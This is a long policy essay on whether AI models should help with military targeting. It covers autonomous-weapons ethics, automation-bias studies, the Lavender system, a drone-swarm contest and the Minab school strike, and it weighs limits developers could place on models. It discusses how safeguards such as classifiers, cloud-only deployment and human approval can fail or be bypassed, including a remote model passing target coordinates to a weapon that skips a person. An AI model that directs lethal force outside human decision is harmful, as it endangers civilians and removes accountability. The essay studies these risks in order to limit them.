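Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, separates two questions that Arkin treats as one, whether a machine could make decisions about killing to an acceptable standard and whether it should make them at all. Asaro thinks it should not, however well it performs, and compares the decision to a trial. A program that always reached the right verdict would still deny defendants the right to have a person consider their case and to question how the rules apply to it. Asaro argues that the law of war depends on the same kind of judgement. To decide whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, for example, someone has to interpret that civilian's actions and intentions.

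Asaro would therefore require "an informed and considered human decision" about the lives at stake in every use of force. This is stricter than the companies' limit. Asaro defines a system as autonomous if it carries out either the "target" or the "engage" step of the kill chain without direct human control. A model that approved the warehouse as a target would count as autonomous even if a pilot then dropped the bomb.

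The comparison with a trial is the weakest part of the argument. An enemy soldier in a trench gets no hearing, and a gunner may shell the trench without knowing who is in it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it matters so much whether a person or a machine does the killing. Sparrow's later argument, in *Robots and Respect*, is that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for the enemy. A response, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed difference from accepted weapons illusory.

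Asaro could answer that an officer at least decided to shell that trench. But an officer also decided to send drones into the valley to attack any launcher until dawn. The officer who sent the drones knows less about what the weapons will hit, but the difference is of degree. It supports tighter limits on area and time more clearly than it supports a ban.

In a 2015 paper, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser make two further objections. The first is that machines can't exercise moral judgement, because programmers would have to write that judgement down as rules, and any set of rules will sometimes give an answer that a sensible person can see is wrong. Philosophical Disquisitions, which examines the paper at length, replied at the time that a machine might learn from examples instead. General models do learn largely this way, so the objection has lost most of its force, though whether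 they have learned enough is a question about reliability.

The second objection is harder to answer. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that someone who kills in war must do so for the right reasons, and that a machine has no reasons in the relevant sense. They ask how we would feel about an army of sociopaths who obeyed every rule but were unmoved by the deaths they caused. Most people would be uneasy about that army, even if it made no mistakes.

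One reply is that the commander's reasons are what count, as they do when a gunner fires a shell. The three philosophers would answer that a shell doesn't choose whom to kill. By that reasoning, a mine that could tell soldiers from children would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to a mine that kills whoever steps on it, because the smarter mine would choose its victims without the right reasons. They accept this awkward result but add that the smarter mine might still be better overall. Their objection is permanent but can be outweighed, for instance if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

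A developer who agrees with them should keep the engagement limit even after the models have passed every test, at least until the models are much better than soldiers. It should also care most about attacks on people, because an attacker owes a considered judgement to people but not to equipment such as a radar dish. Anthropic's published reasons don't commit it to either position.

### Seconds to act, and a lost link

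Missile defence is the usual example of when waiting for a person to decide would be a mistake. Some warships carry guns, such as the Phalanx, that can detect and fire at an incoming missile on their own, since the crew may have only seconds to respond. Sparrow expected such cases to multiply as weapons got faster, until in some kinds of combat a person could not decide in time.

Emil Michael raised missile defence in the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. He told the online publication Pirate Wires that "there has to be automation", and that AI might distinguish a warhead from a decoy or choose an interceptor to suit the warhead's path. He said Anthropic was open to this.

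Missile defence was automated for good reason. The target is normally an object rather than a person, doing nothing is dangerous, and the crew decides in advance when to switch the system on. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) calls a weapon "supervised" if it can go through the whole cycle from observing to acting while a person watches and can disengage it. But these systems can misidentify targets. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew.

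None of this requires a general model. Purpose-built software has controlled defensive guns for decades, and a language model that takes several seconds to answer would be a poor substitute. A developer can therefore keep its engagement limit without leaving a ship undefended. If it wants an exception, it should write one in advance that covers only incoming munitions.

The question is harder when a weapon loses its connection to its supervisor. Sparrow points out that this connection is an obvious target for jamming, and that once one country's weapons can operate without it, other countries will be under pressure to follow. Drones in Ukraine already operate without it for part of the flight. Transformer describes one drone, the Bumblebee, that can complete an attack by itself after a person has selected the target.

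Suppose an operator sends a drone like this after a missile launcher and the link fails. If the drone carries on towards the same launcher, it is behaving like many guided missiles, and a person has chosen the target. But the operator can no longer call it off, so if the launcher pulls up beside the clinic, the attack will go ahead unless the onboard software can detect the clinic and abort. If the drone loses the launcher and picks another vehicle, it has selected a new target without a human decision, which the engagement limit forbids. A sensible rule would let the drone finish an attack on the chosen target within a short time and a small area, and otherwise make it turn back. A general model in a data centre can't help with any of this, because the drone can't reach it without the link.

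### A spoken order to a swarm

The Pentagon's $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms tested the companies' limits in practice. ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes five phases, starting with software and moving on to live tests. The later phases include sharing information about targets and, finally, "launch to termination". A defence official said in January that the way people and machines interact would directly affect the swarm's lethality, so the companies knew they were bidding to work on a lethal weapon.

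| Company | Reported offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No details reported | Advanced, then withdrew on 11 February |
| Anthropic | Claude turns a commander's intent into digital instructions and coordinates the drones, but makes no targeting or weapons decisions | Not selected |
| OpenAI | Its technology translates voice commands, as part of two other firms' bids | Both bids selected |
| SpaceX and xAI | Work across the whole project | Selected |

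Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google left the contest a few weeks after submitting its proposal. The news came out in April, on the day Google confirmed its deal to supply Gemini for classified work. The Next Web interprets the two decisions as drawing a line between selling access to a general model and building a particular weapon. Google's ethics reviewers can easily apply this line because they only have to look at what the company is making, but it does little to control what the military makes with Gemini.

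Anthropic thought its proposal was within its limits. A person familiar with the bid told Bloomberg that the project might eventually produce lethal swarms, but that a human could still monitor the system and stop it. The company also proposed a joint research programme on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. The proposal fits Amodei's definition, in which a fully autonomous weapon takes people out of the loop entirely. It would not satisfy Asaro, because being able to stop an attack is not the same as deciding on one. If the supervisor looks away, the system can attack without anyone having decided that it should, which a requirement for human approval would prevent.

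Translating an order such as "left" into commands is harmless, but to translate "Find the launchers in the valley and hit them," a model has to determine what counts as a launcher, which drones search where, and whether "hit them" means fire on sight or report back first. The officer may not have considered that last point. By the final phase of the contest, a model that only translates could be issuing the order to attack.

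A developer could deal with this by restricting the commands the model can send. It might let the model direct movement and search but not send the command to fire, so that a person has to give that command through a separate channel for each target. The model could still misunderstand the officer, but the mistake would send a drone to the wrong ridge instead of starting an attack. The Decoder reports no comparable restriction on xAI's part in the project.

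### Can a model in a data centre direct a weapon?

OpenAI relies on a different safeguard, keeping its models in the cloud. It reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which OpenAI calls "edge deployment", because the weapon must decide in real time and the enemy can cut its connection to a data centre.

That is sound advice for someone designing a drone, but it doesn't show that other designs are impossible. Asaro anticipated one in 2012, in which a computer almost anywhere in the world receives pictures from a surveillance drone and uses them to direct a guided weapon somewhere else, with no person intervening. Asaro counts this whole arrangement as an autonomous weapon system because its parts need only be connected to each other.

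A hobbyist has already built a crude AI-controlled gun, using OpenAI's voice service to aim and fire a rifle on a motorised mount. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that OpenAI cut off the developer's access. The model ran on OpenAI's servers, and the gun was in a room with its owner, who gave the orders. Cloud deployment had the advantage that OpenAI could withdraw the service.

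Delay rules out fewer targets than one might expect. Waiting five seconds for a model's reply makes no difference if the target is a warehouse, but a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour will move about 55 metres in that time, enough to spoil the aim of a simple bomb. For a moving target, the work can be divided. Transformer describes drones, of a kind already used in Ukraine, on which a cheap onboard computer decides in a split second whether something is a target, and the rest of the processing happens in the cloud. According to The Atlantic, which Transformer quotes, Anthropic rejected the cloud-only argument for this reason. Battlefield networks now include data centres, and the military will want its drones to stay connected to the best models for as long as possible.

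Besides the cloud, OpenAI relies on its contract, its staff and its filters, or classifiers. According to Transformer, a source quoted by The Verge objected that a classifier can't tell whether a person reviewed a decision to attack before the strike. That is correct, because the review takes place outside the conversation that the classifier sees. The source also said that OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block a use that the government had found lawful. OpenAI says it keeps full control over its safeguards, and it is hard to know who is right without the whole contract.

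Cloud-only deployment rules out a drone that carries GPT and searches for targets on its own after losing its link, but it doesn't stop a remote model from choosing a target and sending the coordinates to a weapon that acts on them. To prevent that, OpenAI would need to know what its model's output connects to and forbid any connection to a weapon that bypasses a person. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker noticed that OpenAI had promised only that its technology would not "direct" autonomous weapons, and expected the company to accept a role for its models inside such systems.

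### The work before the final decision

Even an engagement limit with no loopholes covers very little of the kill chain. In May 2026 Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes that their platform can send a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer. Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, writes that the pilot would only have to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on with a phone or tablet. Palantir's UK defence lead said the system could adapt to however much targeting a military wanted to automate, within the law.

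Such software keeps a person at the final step and can automate nearly everything before it. Palantir's representatives did not say that a general model performed any of these steps, but an engagement limit would not prevent it. Under that limit, a model could translate the call about the crates, rank the warehouse second out of twelve sites, write its target folder, estimate the danger to the clinic, recommend a bomb and draft the message to the aircraft, as long as a pilot then released the weapon.

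## Is it enough that a person approves each strike?

The limits AI companies have set at engagement leave the decision to strike with a person. These limits protect people near the target only if the person deciding can recognize a bad target and is willing to reject it. In the case of the warehouse near the clinic, the commander would have to notice that the folder's description of missiles is based on one ambiguous telephone call and some photographs of lorries. Researchers have begun to test how people use a machine's advice in decisions about force, and their results differ considerably.

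### Do people follow bad advice?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated drone missions, one with 135 people at a university and one with 423 people online. In each trial, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

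Although the robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, when it disagreed with them they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment, and from 65% to 41.3% in the second, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

These participants had no way to check the robot's answer and never learned whether they had been right, so it was not foolish to defer to a machine that seemed competent. An officer with a target folder can check a model's answer, given enough time. The participants were therefore more like a commander who sees only a model's summary than one who can read the reports behind it.

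In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task they could check. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, then were offered advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

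*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey, using the same task. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in 8.3% of trials and the survey group in 18.2%, according to adjusted estimates. As a share of all trials, including those with correct advice, the figures are 3.9% and 9%. The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but the trial counts suggest that this includes people whose first answer was already right.

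The cadets switched almost twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Two other studies of military personnel found no sign of automation bias. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone near friendly troops, and asked them whether to shoot. Some films had labels imitating those of AI software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference, whether right or wrong. The cadets could see the object, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be inaccurate.

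*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information removed the difference. But a reviewer can be reluctant to approve strikes without being good at spotting mistakes. Someone who rejects a third of AI nominations at random may look sceptical but will still approve about two-thirds of the bad ones.

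The wider literature suggests that expertise partly explains why the results differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Officers may therefore resist bad advice better than Holbrook's volunteers did. However, none of these military experiments tested tired staff on their four-hundredth target of the day, or tested whether a language model's fluent explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI.

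### Lavender

The best-known account of approval under wartime pressure concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. Abraham (2024) investigated it in *‘Lavender’*, for +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of AI targeting. According to +972 Magazine, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprints, one source said the human role was often a "rubber stamp" and each target got about "20 seconds", to make sure the target was male.

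The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) notes that the magazine put Lavender's error rate at 10%. If that rate held across the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target is male would not save a civilian man Lavender had mistaken for a fighter.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it had no AI system that identifies terrorists and that its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful (The Washington Times, 2024). *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes a reply in which the military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting that officers' use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels their commanders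 had accepted.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot settle the dispute without access to the military's systems. Both accounts may be partly true, because an army can order independent checks that some officers skip. Calling the system a database also settles little, because a database that marks suspected militants is a source of nominations if officers take names from it. If commanders chose the confidence level in advance, they bear more of the responsibility for the errors, but that does not make a man wrongly on the list any safer.

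### A thousand nominations a day

An invented example makes it easier to see what approval can achieve. Suppose a model nominates 1,000 targets a day, roughly the number American forces struck on the first day in Iran, and 10% of the nominations are wrong. Reviewing them for 20 seconds each takes under six hours. At five minutes each, it takes 83 hours. If reviewers approve every target in which they find no error, then

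wrongful approvals = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*),

where *N* is the number of nominations, *p* is the share that are wrong and *c* is the share of errors that the reviewers catch. Suppose also that they catch 20% of errors in 20 seconds and 70% in five minutes.

| Method | *N* | *p* | *c* | Wrongful approvals a day | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds each | 1,000 | 10% | 0.2 | 80 | 5.6 |
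| Five minutes each | 1,000 | 10% | 0.7 | 30 | 83 |
| Fewer nominations, 20 seconds each | 375 | 10% | 0.2 | 30 | 2.1 |
| More accurate nominations, 20 seconds each | 1,000 | 3.75% | 0.2 | 30 | 5.6 |
| Far fewer nominations, five minutes each | 100 | 10% | 0.7 | 3 | 8.3 |

Eighty-three hours is a day's work for ten or eleven people on eight-hour shifts. That is few people for an operation that attacks hundreds of places a day, so an army that spends only 20 seconds on each target probably does so by choice.

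Cutting nominations to 375 also reduces wrongful approvals to 30, but about 8% of approved targets are still wrong, compared with 3% when reviewers take five minutes or the model makes fewer mistakes.

The three quantities also affect one another. With 8.3 hours of review available, 100 nominations get five minutes each and 1,000 get 30 seconds, so lowering *N* tends to raise *c*. Lowering *p* may lower *c*. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. If a better model halved *p* to 5%, but reviewers relaxed and *c* fell from 0.7 to 0.4, there would still be 30 wrongful approvals a day.

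A second reviewer who independently caught 70% of the remaining 30 errors would leave nine. If both reviewers read the same summary by the same model, the second might catch very few.

Requiring a person to approve each strike doesn't cover targets that never reach the reviewer, such as the missile store in the desert if the model fails to list it. Talbert's *The Triage Trap* (2026) describes how AI can determine which options a commander sees before the commander weighs any of them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly object in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems structure a decision before the human enters it.

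Even perfect review would not limit the number of lawful strikes. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to do more. With *c* at 1, every approved strike could be lawful and the destruction could still be far greater than before.

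### What happens to the time saved

Supporters of AI in targeting argue that it can give people more time to judge. Assembling data once took up nearly all of Maven users' time. If a model does that work, they could concentrate on what is in the warehouse. Global Security Review maintains that analysts still verify the intelligence and legal teams still conduct reviews.

Machines can also help people avoid mistakes. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI help raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. They made far fewer mistakes overall, though automation bias accounted for almost half of those that remained. Kahn and colleagues write that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian,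 but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Teaching officers simply to distrust machines would make such mistakes more likely.

The defence is right about what the technology makes possible, but whether it is right about practice depends on how commanders use the time saved. If a model cuts the work on a target folder from an hour to a minute, staff can spend the other 59 minutes examining the target or preparing 59 more folders. Brianna Rosen, quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*, calls human reviews of machine decisions "essentially perfunctory". That contradicts Global Security Review, and neither side gives figures for how many errors reviewers catch.

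### What a model could refuse at approval

The mildest restriction would forbid the model to record an approval. A developer could enforce this by requiring that the model have no access to the part of the system where commanders sign. The restriction would stop software from making the formal decision, but an officer could still click through 1,000 targets in an afternoon.

A developer could also forbid the model to recommend yes or no. Asking officers to decide before they see the advice may not be enough, because Holbrook's participants committed to an answer first and still usually changed it when the robot disagreed. But removing the word "approve" would achieve little if the warehouse still appeared near the top of a ranked list with a high confidence score.

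The legal justification needs more care. Maven can reportedly evaluate the legal grounds for a strike, but there seems to be no published experiment on how a machine-written justification affects lawyers' judgement. Suppose a model writes that a store of ballistic missiles is a military objective and that a night attack would do little harm to the clinic. The memo could state the law correctly, and the strike would still be a mistake if the crates held irrigation pipe. A lawyer who receives a finished memo can correct its wording without questioning the facts, whereas writing the memo would require the lawyer to look for the reasons in the folder.

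The memo is also a record that somebody weighed the decision, so it is much less useful to an investigator if a model wrote it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that models may give officers the answers they want, for example by playing down the expected harm to civilians. A developer therefore has good reason to make its model refuse to draft the justification. Lawyers would lose some time on routine wording, but they could save it by using an ordinary template.

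The model should still be allowed to look for legal problems, because a mistaken objection wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's time, whereas mistaken reassurance can get people killed. The developer could also require the model to show contrary evidence whenever it helps with an approval. For the warehouse, that evidence would be that nobody has seen a missile there and that the man on the telephone never named the building.

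This condition has the most experimental support. *Black Box Warfare* reports in its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. BrainFacts describes a hiring study in which several separate ratings helped users more than a single score, but reminding users that the final decision was theirs did not help. However, the model can show only the contrary evidence that somebody has collected, and a hurried officer may mistake a short list of doubts for a complete one.

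Developers cannot guarantee other safeguards, however they train their models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person accountable for each engagement that uses AI-generated targets, and to have people carefully review every such target at each stage.

### Five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

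The group argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation and understand little more after about seven. One of the two studies it cites is about drivers of automated cars. Unlike a driver, who can see the other cars, an officer looking at a warehouse can't see what is inside.

Five seconds might be enough for an air-defence crew to notice that a supposed missile is moving like a jet, but it is far too short to approve a planned target. At that pace, one person could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. A commander might also come to treat the legal minimum as sufficient. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that time is not enough without training, a good interface and a command culture that expects operators to question the machine.

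Its own account of the Patriot missile system supports that point. After the mistaken attack on the British Tornado, the US Army put launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before the launchers could fire. A tactical director later ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and this automatically triggered an attack on another friendly aircraft. The director did not know, or had forgotten, that the order would have that effect, so extra seconds to decide would not have helped.

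A rule that a person must approve each lethal strike would be more useful as a default, with commanders required to justify exceptions. For that to work, the law should state that the weapon must not fire if nobody responds. Otherwise a supervisor could satisfy the rule by doing nothing for five seconds.

### Testing the people with the model

In *Testing the Limits*, Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, argue that tests of the model alone miss factors that matter in targeting. Companies mostly test models in controlled, static conditions, but in war the result also depends on the data, the interface, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before use that the whole system can operate within the law, instead of waiting for evidence of harm.

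The experiments on automation bias support them. People often followed bad advice when they could not check it and did so much less often when they could, so a benchmark score for GPT or Claude provides very little information about *c*.

An army could measure *c* directly. In an exercise with 1,000 nominations, testers could include 100 they know are false, run the review at the pace they expect in war, and count how many of the 100 the reviewers reject. If the reviewers reject 70, the true value of *c* under those conditions is probably between 0.6 and 0.8. Testers would also have to count the valid targets that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 100 false ones. Reviewers may still behave differently in war than in an exercise where they know nobody will die.

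Such a test would also help judge claims about speed. Shoker and Dorsey describe a Pentagon report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. They object that nobody has independently verified the figure and that saving time does not necessarily improve accuracy.

A developer could require this kind of test as a condition of supplying its model for approval work. The developer would probably have to rely on the Pentagon's own count, and the Pentagon may not have enough staff to count well. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025, and that Hegseth has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers.

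## Should a model refuse to nominate targets?

Officers who approve strikes can judge a target only on the evidence they receive. Most of that evidence enters the target folder at nomination, and a mistake made then may survive every later check. Rosa Villar, a doctoral candidate in international law at the University of Aberdeen, argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that software that proposes targets does its harm at nomination, whatever a person approves afterwards.

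### From information to a recommendation

The argument starts from the law of armed conflict. Like Asaro, Villar holds that deciding whether an attack is lawful requires someone to interpret the circumstances at the time, and that programmers cannot reduce this judgement to a measurement.

Villar does not object to software that only presents information, such as a map showing an intercepted call beside some photographs, because an officer can still decide what the information means. Software that generates target profiles instead picks out the features it treats as relevant, finds people or places that share them, and recommends a target. The features may have no legal significance, and the officer sees the recommendation without the context that gave the data meaning. Villar calls the result "weaponized data". An officer who approves the recommendation cannot repeat the reasoning behind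 it, so requiring human approval mainly makes the process look legitimate.

Deciding whether a farmer with a telephone is acting as a lookout takes a great deal more context than deciding whether a tank is a military objective, although someone still has to consider who is standing near the tank. The argument is therefore strongest for people, and for buildings that become targets only through their use.

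Whether officers can repeat the reasoning depends on the software. If a system gives a man a score of 0.83 after comparing hundreds of features of his phone use, an officer could read his call records for a week without seeing where the score came from. A general model can work from documents, quote the sentence it relies on and give its date. If it nominates the warehouse near the clinic because of one call and five photographs, the officer can read the transcript of the call and look at the photographs. Villar's claim that AI does not infer context also fits pattern-matching software better than current general models, which can read that the clinic shuts at night and allow for it.

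A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its recommendation, but the officer has to decide whether the evidence shows a military objective, and that doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. Omissions are a bigger problem, since the officer won't see a report that the model left out. Reading the evidence also takes time. At 30 seconds for each of six documents, a reviewer would need three minutes per target, or 50 hours for 1,000 targets.

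Commanders also can't reconstruct the conclusions that human analysts give them. But when an analyst compiles a target folder, at least one person has interpreted the evidence, and the commander can ask what made the analyst suspicious. When a model compiles it and an officer skims the summary, perhaps nobody has interpreted anything. This narrower version of Villar's argument is convincing. It supports requiring a person to judge the underlying evidence before a target goes on a list, but it doesn't show that a model must never propose one.

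### How often would a model be wrong?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to generative models in targeting because they are inaccurate. Khlaaf writes that they fabricate outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", and are unlikely to solve tasks that differ from those in their training data. Khlaaf also argues that if Anthropic thinks its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable for decision support, which differs mainly in adding a person who is prone to automation bias.

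Khlaaf does not tie the 50% to a particular model or task, and it poorly describes the leading models in late 2026. In *WARBENCH*, the best commercial models complied with the law of war in about nine out of ten decisions, and newer models have since replaced them. Current models also solve many problems that were not in their training data. But no published test measures how often a general model nominates the wrong building. Such a test would be hard to build, because the testers would have to know what was inside hundreds of buildings while giving the model only patchy intelligence about them.

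Critics also often cite figures about different software. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) repeats Maven's low accuracy rates from 2024, but those rates measured Maven's computer vision and did not involve Claude. Mistakes in computer vision can still reach a general model. If the vision system labels a tractor as a tank, the model may repeat the error in a fluent summary.

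General models make mistakes too. In *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, Torpey (2026) describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. A false claim about cargo is especially dangerous because nobody can check it by looking at the outside of the ship. We can't tell from one case how common such mistakes are.

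Khlaaf infers that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable for decision support. That follows only if reviewers catch few of the model's wrong nominations. If they catch most of them, Anthropic can consistently hold that a model is too unreliable to attack alone but good enough to advise.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Torpey reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Michigan Public (2026) reports at least 165 civilians killed, and Iranian state media at least 175 people.

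The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. According to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of a Washington Post investigation, satellite images show that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the compound as a military site.

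The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and an agency is responsible for updating each entry. For this site, that was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency itself or Central Command's intelligence staff. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. Three sources told CNN that staff had also ignored repeated automatic alerts to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

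The role of AI is less clear. Torpey summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records, though it is unclear why. But Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school* reports that anonymous officials told The New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blame the people who gathered the intelligence and built the target lists.

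These accounts are compatible. People had probably made the original mistake years earlier, and Maven then moved the site up the list while its users trusted it to catch errors it may never have checked for. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude, rather than Maven's other software, recommended the school.

Torpey reports that Palantir denied responsibility for the data that goes into Maven and for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that it told Bloomberg that nothing showed its software had failed. Anthropic declined to comment to the Post, and Amodei later said the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models.

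The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, though a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that military staff completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, but months later their leaders had not ordered the third, a standard review of the intelligence. Amnesty International USA notes that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation.

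In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". This is the fullest official finding so far, but the mission is not a court, and the Pentagon declined to comment on its report.

### Would any limit have saved the school?

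A limit at the engagement stage would not have prevented the strike, since nobody has suggested that software launched the missiles without a human decision. A rule against nominating people would not have applied because the military target was a building, and a rule against inferring targets from behaviour would not have applied because the entry came from an old label.

It is harder to say what would have happened if models could not nominate targets at all. The site was probably in the files before any model analysed it. A former senior defence official told the Post, "If it wasn't already on a target list, I would be surprised." Without Maven's ranking, planners might have reached the compound days later, after someone had examined a new photograph. They might equally have put a Revolutionary Guard compound near the top of the list by hand. A ban on only general models would have left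 Maven's other algorithms in place.

The strike on the school would have been less likely if every nomination had required dated sources and a recent check. The dates would have shown that the military label predated the wall. Albergotti points out that an internet search might have prevented the strike, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. A general model could run that search for every building on a list.

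But staff had reportedly ignored the existing alerts, so another warning might have achieved nothing. The model would have to refuse to list the site until someone had confirmed its current use. Staff could still add it by hand, but they would know that no one had confirmed its use. The Pentagon would also need people to make the checks. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

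The CIA's wrong address for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had a similar cause. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our workforce has been spread thin", according to TRT World.

### Four limits and four targets

A developer that wants to limit target nomination has several possible limits to choose from. Google's reported contract gives little guidance, because the phrase "target selection" in it may cover only selection by an autonomous weapon. The table applies four possible limits to four targets.

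| Limit on the model | Tank in a field | Bridge | Named commander | Man whose phone fits a profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nomination at all | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Objects only | Helps | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| Nothing inferred from patterns of behaviour | Helps | Helps if a report shows military use, refuses if only traffic suggests it | Helps if records show the rank | Refuses |
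| Only with dated sources and a no-strike check | Helps, given a recent image | Helps, given evidence of military use | Helps, given evidence of identity | May help, citing the phone records |

A total ban on nominating targets is hardest to justify for tanks. A tank is military by nature, and most mistakes will be about whether one is present. A Ukrainian drone developer told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. That is a reason to keep people searching, but an AI developer already willing to supply an army would struggle to explain why its model should refuse to point out a tank.

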